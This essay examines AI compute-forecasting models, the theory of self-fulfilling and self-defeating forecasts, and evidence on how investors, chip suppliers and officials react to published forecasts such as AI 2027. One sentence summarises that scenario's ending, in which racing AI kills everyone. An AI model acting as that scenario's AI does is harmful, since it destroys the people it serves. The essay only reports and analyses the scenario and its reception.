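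In METR's model, compute growth slows after 2029 whatever AI has achieved by then. A developer whose AI did 99% of its research would probably find it easy to raise money for chips, but the model gives it the same compute as a developer whose AI had stalled. METR says its compute series approximates the AI Futures Model's after 2030, and that neither model includes the economic feedback in GATE. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, partly adjusts for this in his own forecast. He expects a faster takeoff than the model calculates because AI may also automate chip research, chip production and much of the economy.

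The August 2026 revision added ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers. The AI Futures Project also offers a simple extrapolation of uplift. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2×, that the amount above 1× doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20×. On these estimates, the amount above 1× grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which would put an Automated Coder around May 2028. The extrapolation has no compute input, so a halt in data-centre construction would not change its date. The full model does adjust for compute, staff and AI's contribution to research.

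The revision also relates AI capabilities to the leading developer's revenue, which has risen 10-fold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much the developer of an Automated Coder would earn, then use this relationship to estimate how capable the Automated Coder would be. Compute is still a series that the forecasters supply, so higher revenue doesn't lead to more chips in the model. They had not updated the series since December 2025, although one of them says he now expects more capital spending.

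### The five models compared

"Given" means that the modeller supplies the driver's path, and "computed" means that the model calculates it.

| Driver | Cotra | Direct Approach | Davidson | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Given | Given | Computed | Computed | Given, within compute |
| Chip efficiency | Given | Given | Computed | Computed | Given, within compute |
| Algorithms | Given | Given | Computed | Computed | Computed |
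| Data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Research labour | Absent | Absent | Computed for AI | Absent | Given for people, computed for AI |
| Policy | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

GATE has no research labour because its research input is money.

No model calculates what governments will do, though users can test some policies. Epoch suggests extending GATE to study taxes and subsidies. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Model has explicitly simulated the leading developer's training run, which lets users estimate the effect of a policy that reduces compute. In each case the user sets the policy, and the model does not tighten it in response to more capable AI. The AI Futures forecasts are also conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.

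### Why computing a driver doesn't make it respond to forecasts

No driver in the table would change just because the forecaster published a different number, and that includes the ones marked "computed".

In Cotra's model, the Direct Approach and the AI Futures Model, the modeller sets the path of spending or compute in advance. In Davidson's model, spending changes when AI becomes able to do more tasks. Investors in that model respond only to what AI can do now, so they spend the same amount whether forecasters expect those abilities in 2030 or 2050.

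GATE's planner looks ahead, but it already knows everything the model could forecast. If Epoch solved the model and published the result that investment would reach 15% of world output in five years, the planner would learn nothing, because it had already chosen that path. If Epoch made an arithmetic mistake and published 5%, the planner would know the figure was wrong and keep to its plan.

Investors in Davidson's model could therefore learn something from a forecast, though they ignore it, while investors in GATE already have perfect foresight. With the invented figures used earlier, spending under Davidson's rule rises from $100 billion in 2026 to $150 billion in 2027, because investors wait to see AI's usefulness, which becomes clear in 2028. With perfect foresight, they know in 2026 what is coming and start growing spending at 2.5× at once, so it reaches $250 billion in 2027. A correct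 forecast published in 2026 could have moved 2027 spending to anywhere between those two figures, depending on how many investors believed it.

Perfect foresight can describe a world in which everyone has read and believes a correct forecast. A modeller could run GATE with and without investor uncertainty and use the difference in investment as a rough estimate of how much a trusted forecast of the technology could matter. The estimate's accuracy would depend on GATE's model of investment, which is unrealistic with default settings.

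GATE's uncertainty add-on comes closest to including a response to forecasts, because its investors can change their beliefs. But they do so only when they see what AI can do, not when they read a published forecast. A modeller could let them treat forecasts as evidence too. For example, investors might give the lower compute requirement a 50% probability and then read a forecast that automation will come soon. If they think forecasters publish such a forecast 60% of the time when the lower figure is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, their probability rises to 60%. Investment would then depend on what forecasters publish and how much investors trust them.

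### Whether perfect foresight describes rival companies

Developers look ahead, spending heavily on compute before they have the revenue to pay for it, and they can test models that outsiders haven't seen. Forecasters rely on developers for some of their data. For example, Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast coding uplift grows draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported a median speedup of 1.25× in September 2025 and an average of 4× with a model Anthropic was using internally by February 2026. Anthropic would learn little about its own productivity from a forecast based on those surveys.

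The amount developers spend is harder to interpret. When Epoch published GATE in March 2025, it said the model predicted investment in compute of over 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, which implies that the level was about 0.2%. Epoch now expects capital spending on AI to approach 1% of world output in 2026. The 0.2% and 1% figures may not cover the same spending, but investment seems to have risen several-fold and to be still far below the 20% that GATE's planner chooses at once. This could mean that investors can't foresee the returns, but it could equally mean that GATE overstates them or that investors expect competitors and customers to get most of them.

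Revisions to developers' plans are better evidence that they lack perfect foresight, because a planner with perfect foresight would never need to revise. OpenAI cut its spending plans through 2030 and raised them again within months, and changes of definition probably don't explain all of that. Outside specialists have also made large errors, including Cotra and Davidson in their forecasts of algorithmic progress. Developers presumably knew more about their own algorithms than Cotra or Davidson did, but probably not enough to predict a decade of progress.

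GATE also leaves out rivalry, so fear of falling behind never raises investment in the model. Epoch used a single planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". GATE's optional add-on for research spillovers reduces investment by making the planner undervalue research, as a company might if competitors could copy its results. Fear of falling behind is plausible, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4× a year and of OpenAI's at 3×. If both rates held, Anthropic's spending would grow by a third relative to OpenAI's every year.

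Rivalry gives companies a reason to read forecasts even if they know everything about the technology. Suppose that two developers each have to decide whether to build a huge data centre or wait, with these invented payoffs:

| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A builds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A planner who owned both companies would have them both wait, for a total payoff of 10. Separate companies might also both wait, since neither would gain by building alone. But if each expects the other to build, both build, and neither would gain by waiting instead. A can't tell from the payoffs alone which of these will happen, so it has to estimate the probability p that B builds. A's expected payoff is 4 − p if it builds and 5 − 5p if it waits, so it should build if p is above 25%.

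Suppose developer A waits if it thinks there is a 20% chance that developer B will build, but builds if it thinks the chance is 30%. A widely read forecast that large developers are about to expand might raise A's estimate from 20% to 30%, and A would then build. B can reason the same way about A, so the forecast may come true even though it contained no new information about AI. A planner can't respond like this because it has no rival whose plans it must guess.

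The result depends on the payoffs. If a company that built alone got 7 instead of 4, each would do better by building, regardless of what the other did, and a forecast about rivals would not change either company's decision. Some people in the industry may see the competition this way, in which case perfect foresight would be a reasonable simplification even for rivals. Testing this would require knowing whether developers would slow down if they were confident that their competitors would. Their spending alone can't show that, because it looks the same whether they build out of fear of each other or would have built anyway.

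Perfect foresight is most defensible as an assumption about what a developer knows of its own models over the next year or so. It is much less plausible for investors, chip suppliers and officials, who can't test unreleased models and may have to rely only on published forecasts and the developers' claims.

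## What publishing a forecast does to its accuracy

Investors, suppliers and officials can make a published forecast wrong by acting on it. Since the 1920s, economists have argued about whether a forecast of human behaviour can be self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have read it and responded. In 1954 three economists showed that such a forecast exists under fairly mild mathematical conditions. Finding it is harder than proving that it exists, and it isn't always the best forecast to publish.

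A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it moves the outcome towards it, and self-defeating if publishing it moves the outcome away. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will probably be back soon, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the prediction turns out wrong even though it was useful.

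### Morgenstern's objection

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern published the classic argument against economic forecasts in 1928. According to *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), he was attacking the Harvard Economic Service, which forecast business conditions from a set of "ABC curves". Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for such regular patterns. He also argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", an objection that would apply even to a forecaster who had found the patterns.

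Morgenstern's example was Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, two equally clever men who each try to guess what the other will do. If Moriarty works out Holmes's plan, Holmes can foresee that and change the plan, and Moriarty can foresee the change. Morgenstern saw no end to this chain of guesses and thought it would get worse with more than two people.

A forecaster of AI compute can get stuck in the same way. Suppose she expects growth of 0.5 OOM a year. She realises that developers who read this forecast will order more chips, so she raises it to 0.55. Developers will respond to that figure too, so it will also be wrong. An astronomer doesn't have this problem, because publishing a prediction of an eclipse doesn't change when it happens. Morgenstern stressed this difference between natural and social events.

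### The reply of 1954

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, answered Morgenstern in the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of their argument. It begins with Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between a private prediction, which nobody else sees and which therefore changes nothing, and a public one, which can change the outcome. A response function R gives the outcome that follows each public forecast:

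outcome = R(forecast)

A forecast x is self-consistent if x = R(x), where R(x) is the outcome after x is published. At least one such forecast exists if the outcome must lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point is correct after publication.

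The argument needs only a bounded outcome and a continuous R, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For several linked quantities, such as prices in different markets, the three economists used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to more dimensions.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects that the main issue in Simon's proof isn't really mathematical. The objection has some force, because the proof assumes that people respond to forecasts regularly enough for a response function to exist, and topology can't show whether they do. But the proof does refute Morgenstern's claim, as he stated it, that people's reactions to a forecast are enough to make it wrong.

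### A worked example

Suppose that developers expect the compute of the largest training run to grow by 0.4 OOM a year, or about 2.5-fold. If nobody publishes a forecast, it will actually grow by 0.5 OOM, or about 3.2-fold, because each developer underestimates its rivals' plans. These figures are invented, and so is the response function:

outcome = 0.5 + b × (forecast − 0.4)

Here b is the strength of the response. If b is 0.5, a forecast that exceeds developers' expectations by 0.1 raises growth by 0.05. If b is negative, high forecasts reduce growth, for example because they alarm officials or investors. Setting the forecast and the outcome both equal to x gives the self-consistent forecast:

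x = (0.5 − 0.4b) ÷ (1 − b)

| b | Growth after a forecast of 0.4 | Growth after 0.5 | Growth after 0.6 | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | about 0.47 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | −0.1 |

A forecast of 0.4 has no effect in any row because developers already believe it, but it is wrong, since growth is 0.5. A forecast's effect on behaviour depends on how far it is from what readers believed, not on its accuracy. A forecast can therefore move growth away from the forecast value even when b is positive. If b is 0.5, a forecast of 0.45 is above developers' expectations and raises growth from 0.5 to 0.525, which makes the forecast less accurate than if nobody had read it.

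A positive b also makes bad forecasts look more accurate. If b is 0.5 and a forecaster publishes a growth forecast of 0.8, growth turns out to be 0.7. She appears to have missed by 0.1, but she would have missed by 0.3 if she had not published.

Suppose the forecaster doesn't know b, and each year publishes the growth that followed her last forecast. If b is 0.5, she publishes 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, halving her distance from 0.6 each time. If b is −0.5, she publishes 0.5, 0.45, 0.475 and 0.4625, alternating above and below 0.47 but getting closer. If b is 1.2, she publishes 0.5, 0.62, 0.76 and 0.94, and each step is larger than the last. The self-consistent forecast is then −0.1, meaning that the largest run shrinks by a fifth every year, and her forecasts move away from it.

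When b = 1.2, the forecast can't keep rising with each republication, because chip supply limits growth. If growth can't exceed 1.0 OOM a year, the republished forecast climbs to 1.0 and stays there. The limit makes 1.0 a second self-consistent forecast, alongside −0.1. To find this second one, a forecaster would need to know about chip factories but hardly anything about developers' beliefs.

Republication can also fail to reach a self-consistent forecast when one exists. If b is −1.2, the successive forecasts are 0.5, 0.38, 0.52 and 0.35, and they swing ever more widely around 0.445. Someone who knew the response function could solve the equation, publish 0.445 and be right. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, made this point to the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken them to mean that a correct public forecast is possible when a series of revised forecasts converges.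 They called that a tempting mistake. Their theorem concerns whether a self-consistent forecast exists, and Morgenstern's endless chain of revised forecasts is only one way of looking for it.

### The stable forecast and the best one

In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, brought the problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. They replace the single forecast with a model that makes predictions about many people, and the response function with a "distribution map", which gives the data that results from using each possible model. For instance, if a bank's model predicts that a customer will default, the bank may charge that customer more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

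Machine-learning engineers usually handle changing data by retraining the model on the latest data, which is the same as republishing a forecast. The 2020 work shows that repeated retraining settles down if, roughly, the data do not respond too strongly to the model compared with how sharply the penalty for errors rises. For a single number and squared error, this means that b, the change in the outcome per unit change in the forecast, must lie between −1 and 1. Each republication then multiplies the distance from the self-consistent forecast by b.

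The most useful distinction for forecasters is between performatively stable and performatively optimal models. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that results from its use. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that its own use produces. In the worked example, the self-consistent forecast is both, because its error is zero. When some error is unavoidable, the two goals can lead to different models.

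For example, suppose b is 0.5 again, but growth varies randomly around the value the formula gives. Its standard deviation is a quarter of the forecast, perhaps because high forecasts lead developers to take on risky projects.

| Published forecast | Average growth | Standard deviation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.0180 |

The forecast of 0.6 is stable, since growth averages exactly 0.6 after its publication. Publishing a forecast of 0.48 instead gives a 20% lower squared error, even though that forecast is too low on average, because it makes the industry more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, or reducing error by making the world easier to forecast, and distinguish it from learning, in which the forecaster fits the world as it is.

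A forecaster who has always published 0.6 couldn't discover the better forecast from past results. Growth has averaged 0.6, and a forecast of 0.48 would have scored much worse against those results, with a squared error of 0.037. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) add that checking stability takes only the data that one model has produced, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how every alternative would have turned out. Nobody can rerun 2026 with a different forecast of AI compute, so a forecaster can hope to establish only that a forecast is stable.

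It isn't obvious that the forecaster should publish the optimal forecast of 0.48. Readers planning power stations would be better served by 0.6, which is correct on average. The forecaster may also care more about the outcome than about her score. With b at 0.5, an organisation that wanted slower growth could publish 0.2 and reduce growth from 0.5 to 0.4, though its forecast would then be wrong by 0.2.

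### A regulator with a threshold

The reply to Morgenstern can fail if the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose a regulator restricts large data centres whenever the published forecast exceeds 0.5 OOM a year. If growth is 0.3 OOM a year with the restriction and 0.6 without it, no published forecast can be accurate.

No single number is self-consistent here, because any forecast of 0.5 or less leads to growth of 0.6 and any forecast above 0.5 leads to growth of 0.3. On the drawing, the curve jumps across the diagonal at 0.5 without touching it. A forecaster who keeps publishing the latest result as the next forecast will alternate between 0.6 and 0.3 forever.

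A forecast of 0.5 has the smallest error, and it is always 0.1 too low. It is the most accurate because it keeps the regulator from acting, so growth is 0.6, which is the outcome the regulator set the threshold to prevent. A forecaster judged only by accuracy would have a reason to forecast just under the threshold.

There are several ways to avoid the problem, and each gives something up.

- **Blur the threshold.** If the regulator's chance of acting rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 0.4 to certainty at 0.6, average growth becomes a continuous function of the forecast. The self-consistent forecast is then 0.48, with a 40% chance of restrictions. But 0.48 is only an average, and actual growth will still be 0.3 or 0.6.
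- **Publish a range.** Growth will lie within "0.3 to 0.6" whether or not the regulator responds to the range by acting. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) generalises this idea. It replaces the single estimate with a set of estimates, and uses a theorem that requires the response to preserve order instead of being continuous. The theorem also picks out one particular self-consistent set, which Brouwer's theorem can't do. The set is never empty, and if publication has no effect it shrinks to the ordinary single estimate.
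- **Forecast each case separately.** "0.6 if the regulator doesn't act and 0.3 if it does" is correct either way. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies this to Covid-19, where a forecast of many infections may lead to measures that prevent them. A forecast of infections with and without the measures escapes the problem.

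Separate forecasts work only if publication affects the outcome solely through the regulator's decision. If developers read the forecast and rush to order chips before restrictions arrive, growth under restrictions won't be 0.3, and the forecaster must also condition on the rush.

### Calibrated forecasts can be found but may be useless

A forecaster can also choose her number at random. Suppose she publishes 0.5 two times out of three and 0.51 the rest of the time. Growth is 0.6 after the first number and 0.3 after the second. Her forecasts average 0.503 and growth averages 0.5, so she is almost exactly right on average, but each forecast misses by 0.1 or 0.21.

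Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that something like this is always possible. His standard is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events to which she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. He proves that a calibrated forecaster can exist however people respond to her forecasts, jumps included, and that an efficient procedure will find the forecasts:

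1. In each round, an algorithm publishes a forecast and observes the outcome. One such algorithm keeps a weighted total of its past errors, in which errors from similar forecasts count most, and publishes a number at which that total is zero.
2. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of the past rounds at random and uses the forecasting rule from that round.

The algorithm keeps its guarantee whatever form the response takes, because it does so even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. In the regulator's case, forecasts below 0.5 are always too low and those above it are always too high, so the algorithm ends up near 0.5, where the errors cancel.

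Perdomo then shows that a calibrated forecast may give readers no information. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point higher than the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if the forecast is above 50%. A calibrated forecaster ends up publishing about 50%, and the event is then about as likely to happen as not. Her average squared error is 0.25, close to the worst possible in this example. If she published 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and her error would be 0.01. Publishing 100% would be equally accurate, because the event would happen 99% of the time.

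If each company will adopt a new chip standard only when it expects the others to, a published forecast of a 0% chance that the industry adopts it and a forecast of 100% could both prove accurate. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The choice depends on whether the standard is a good idea, which a forecaster may not feel entitled to decide.

The guarantee also takes a long time to apply to anything that happens once a year. For an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, Perdomo's bound requires more than 6,000 rounds to ensure, with 95% confidence, that forecasts are within 0.1 of outcomes on average. This is the worst case, and an easy problem may need far fewer rounds. Still, someone forecasting each year's largest training run gets only one observation a year, and the industry will have changed long before they have a hundred.

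### A few developers who make their own forecasts

These results assume that the forecaster knows the response function or can learn it by repetition. Repetition isn't realistic for AI compute, and knowing the function requires a lot of information. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation in it, including how far suppliers will believe her. The self-consistent forecast depends on how far they believe her, so she may never find it even if it exists. He also cites a 1964 extension by K. Rothschild, in which producers decide how much to supply before they know the price. There, the price settles through smaller and smaller swings if the public forecast is perfect, but never settles if it is imperfect.

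A wrong guess about b does limited damage if its sign is right. Suppose a forecaster's private estimate of growth is 0.5, but she believes b is 0.5 and so publishes 0.6. If b is really 0.7, growth is 0.64 and she misses by 0.04, compared with 0.07 if she had ignored the response and published 0.5. If b is really −0.5, growth is 0.4 and she misses by 0.2, four times as much as if she had published 0.5. A forecaster who isn't sure of the sign should therefore probably publish her private estimate, and look at how developers, suppliers and governments have reacted in the past before trying to correct for their response.

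Continuity is a reasonable assumption when many small firms respond, since each reacts at a slightly different point and the total changes smoothly. Palacio-Vera's model likewise assumes that no individual's action noticeably affects the total. He divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes her fully, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because her forecast gives people something to agree on.

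A handful of AI developers don't fit that model well. One company's decision to build a gigawatt data centre can sharply change the total that it and its rivals are trying to predict. The size of the largest training run also depends on whichever developer trains it, so the average response may hardly matter. Suppose that the leading developer will increase the largest run by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year whatever anyone publishes, and a rival will match any published forecast up to 0.7, the most it can afford. A forecast of 0.45 leads to growth of 0.5, because the rival stays behind the leader, but a forecast of 0.6 leads to growth of 0.6. Any forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 would come true if published, so the forecaster can't choose among them on accuracy, even though the two ends of that range differ by a factor of four in compute after three years. If the rivals also guess about each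 other's plans, working out the response becomes a problem in game theory.

The standard model of performative prediction also assumes that the world reacts to each predictive model as if it were the first anyone had used, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, although some extensions drop this assumption. But developers remember earlier forecasts, and the data centres they build last for years. Once a forecaster has published 0.6 and developers have come to expect it, publishing 0.6 again gives them no new information. Growth then stays at 0.6 if they raised their budgets permanently, or returns to 0.5 if they placed a single large order.

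The starting point is also uncertain, because outsiders cannot observe what developers expected before publication. The worked example puts this at 0.4. If they had expected 0.5, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.5 for any b other than 1. If a forecaster then published 0.6 to allow for developers' response, the adjustment itself would cause an error. For a leading developer that knows more than the forecaster, b is close to zero, though its investors and suppliers may still respond strongly.

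Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If so, published forecasts will often be close to what developers already believe. This agreement will be poor evidence that either group is right, because both may have drawn on the same conversations.

Using more data may not make a published forecast more accurate. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied public predictions in a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Forecasters of AI compute use a broad range of data, such as company filings, power contracts, chip sales and press leaks. However, Jordan's economy of traders differs greatly from an industry in which one company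 can rent another's data centre.

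## How developers, suppliers and governments have responded to forecasts

To account for reactions to a published forecast, a forecaster has to know how strong they are and in which direction they go. The best evidence comes from chip makers, who planned around a published schedule for about two decades. AI developers and officials also read forecasts, but it is much harder to show that the forecasts changed what they did.

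### Separating forecasts from the news

Forecasters and developers follow the same news about AI, so their numbers tend to rise together. Suppose that a developer's planned growth in spending depends partly on the news and partly on a published forecast:

planned growth = a × news + c × forecast

Here "news" is the growth that visible progress would justify, and c measures the forecast's influence. The forecaster reads the same news, so the forecast equals the news plus some error. Substituting that into the developer's rule gives:

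planned growth = (a + c) × news + c × error

If a, the weight a developer puts on news, is 1 and c, the weight it puts on the forecast, is 0, the developer ignores forecasts. If a is 0.8 and c is 0.2, forecasts affect its plans. When the forecaster makes no error, planned growth is the same in both cases, so nobody could use the record to tell which one applies. "Error" here means everything in the forecast that the news doesn't explain, including a change of method. Analysts therefore learn most from cases in which the forecast changed and the news didn't.

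The AI Futures Project supplied one such case in December 2025. It moved its forecast of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, mostly because it had changed its model. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most AI data centres:

| Year | Capital spending | Change from previous year |
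|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | |
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | +51% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | +69% |
| 2026 (mostly the companies' own forecasts) | $755 billion | +98% |
| 2027 (Wachter and Wachter's estimate) | $1,090 billion | +44% |

If these companies had been following the AI Futures Project's date, their plans for 2026 should have grown more slowly after the revision, but they nearly doubled. This is evidence against a strong response to that forecast, though not against a response to forecasts in general. Revenue was rising at the same time, and Sarma and colleagues consider such revisions small compared with the shift towards earlier dates over the previous five years.

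The table also shows that spending rose sharply in 2024. Companies had set most of that year's budgets before either of the two best-known forecasts of fast AI progress appeared: "Situational Awareness" in June 2024 and *AI 2027* in April 2025.

### Moore's law and the chip roadmaps

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. At this stage he was adjusting the forecast to the data.

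The forecast became a target when the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Sarma and colleagues say the roadmaps let companies, investors and governments coordinate long-term planning and research. Chip makers needed this coordination because a new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software from many firms. A firm can't sell its product if it is ready two years before the others, and it delays them all if it is two years late. With a shared date, each firm knows when to be ready, even if the date has little scientific basis.

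Chip makers also tried to beat the schedule. Successive editions of the roadmap moved the date for chips with 130-nanometre features:

| Edition of the roadmap | Expected year |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 |
| 1997 | 2003 |
| 1999 | 2002 |
| 2001 | 2001 |

Competition may explain why the roadmap's dates moved earlier. A company that knows its rivals are working towards 2004 gains by arriving in 2003, and once several companies aim for 2003, the next roadmap has to adopt that date. In that case, publishing the date sped up the industry and made the forecast wrong. But the dates would also have moved earlier if the 1994 edition was simply too cautious and companies would have reached 130 nanometres in 2001 without seeing it.

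Moore's testimony and the industry's use of the roadmaps are still the strongest evidence that a forecast has influenced the technology it predicted. Nobody can say how large the influence was, because there was no second chip industry without a roadmap for comparison. The roadmaps were also partly plans, written by the companies that would carry them out, so an outsider's forecast of AI compute would probably have less effect. A shared target also could not remove physical and financial limits. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016, after progress had slowed and only a handful of companies could still make the most advanced chips.

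AI has no equivalent document. Developers announce their own plans and analysts publish trend lines, but chip, memory and power companies haven't agreed on a schedule with them for the next five years.

### What suppliers build for

Cloud companies seem to rely on contracts more than on forecasts. Wachter and Wachter estimated 2027 spending for five companies from their regulatory filings, because none had given formal guidance for that year. The $285 billion estimate for Amazon depends partly on commitments to use computing capacity built on its Trainium chips, 2 gigawatts by OpenAI and 5 gigawatts by Anthropic. The $255 billion estimate for Alphabet reflects contracts to supply its AI chips. Microsoft's leases that were signed but not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to its filings.

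When OpenAI or Anthropic commits to several gigawatts of data center capacity, it is acting on its own forecast of demand. Cloud companies respond to these private forecasts, which reach them as contracts. A published forecast could still matter indirectly, if it influenced the managers who sign the contracts or the lenders who finance the data centers.

Companies further up the supply chain have been more cautious. Leicht judged in *Homeostatic AI Progress* (2025) that the people who license power supply and expand chip factories were much too sceptical about future demand. Dean likewise expected makers of packaging and memory to grow faster than they planned.

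Suppliers have a good reason to distrust forecasts of shortage, because a shortage encourages customers to order more than they need. Suppose that buyers together need 1 million chips and the manufacturer can make 800,000:

1. An analyst forecasts that buyers will receive 80% of what they order.
2. A buyer who needs 100 chips therefore orders 125. Everyone does the same, so orders rise to 1.25 million and the manufacturer can fill only 64% of them.
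3. Buyers now expect 64%, so they order 1.56 million chips and receive 51%.

The shortage looks worse in every round, although buyers still need 1 million chips and receive 800,000. No forecast above zero for the share of orders filled can come true, because the actual share is always 0.8 times what buyers expected. A manufacturer that mistook orders for demand after the third step would build over 50% more capacity than its customers need. In 2001 the network equipment maker Cisco took a charge of more than $2 billion for surplus stock, after customers who had over-ordered during a shortage cancelled their orders.

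Customers inflate their orders only if cancelling is cheap. Oracle has disclosed that some customers pay in advance or bring their own chips, and by one outside estimate Anthropic must pay about 80% of its long-term commitments whether or not it uses the capacity. Customers on such terms have little reason to inflate their orders. But these contracts are for data-centre capacity. The terms of chip and memory orders are mostly private, so duplicate orders may still account for some of the demand those suppliers see.

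Published forecasts have directly influenced some investors. In "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that AGI was near and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he then launched a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, which mostly invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. That sum is about 0.4% of what the five large companies spent in 2025. When a fund buys existing shares, the companies receive no new cash, although they may be able to raise money more cheaply.

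### Whether forecasts feed a race

*AI 2027* describes an American company and a Chinese one racing to build superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI kills everyone, and in the other, the American company slows down in time. Critics say the scenario's vivid description makes such a race more likely.

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who researches the societal effects of AI, objects that *AI 2027* presents its events as almost inevitable and says little about the points at which people could change course. She compares the effect to venture capital, where excitement about a product attracts the money that then makes it win. Hanania makes a similar case against "Situational Awareness" in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*. He thinks the surest way to start an arms race is for both sides to believe one is inevitable. As a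 precedent for forecasts with harmful effects, he cites China's one-child policy, which he says was inspired by alarmist predictions of population growth.

The *AI 2027* team denies trying to bring about its own prediction, and a footnote in the scenario says they hope it doesn't happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, responded to the criticism in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He worries that AI companies will use the scenario to pitch investors and to excuse cutting corners on safety, which he says keeps him up at night "a bit". But he thinks it makes little difference to their fundraising or behaviour, because they would find something else to cite. He also thinks the benefits of public awareness outweigh the risk, and says it would be silly not to warn that a bus is heading for a cliff in case the driver accelerates.

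Huang thinks Kokotajlo underrates his own influence and should have waited to publish the scenario until his policy recommendations were ready to go with it. The evidence on whether Kokotajlo underrates his influence is mixed.

The scenario reached some of the people it describes. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and team members gave a talk at OpenAI. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

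Vance's answer doesn't show whether the scenario influenced him, because we don't know what he would have said without reading it. Critics can say that he was still worried about losing the race after reading a scenario about the dangers of racing, while defenders can say that a vice president was at least willing to consider a pause.

The official response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" is just as hard to interpret. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The essay may have influenced the commission, but concern about Chinese competition in AI was much older. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions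 of dollars in public money to compete. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that regulation could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. A national commission argued for much higher spending on AI in 2021, and the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

This history supports Kokotajlo's claim that companies would have cited something else, because they had been doing so for years. But it doesn't show that the forecasts had no effect, since a prominent forecast may have persuaded officials who had dismissed the same story from companies with something to sell.

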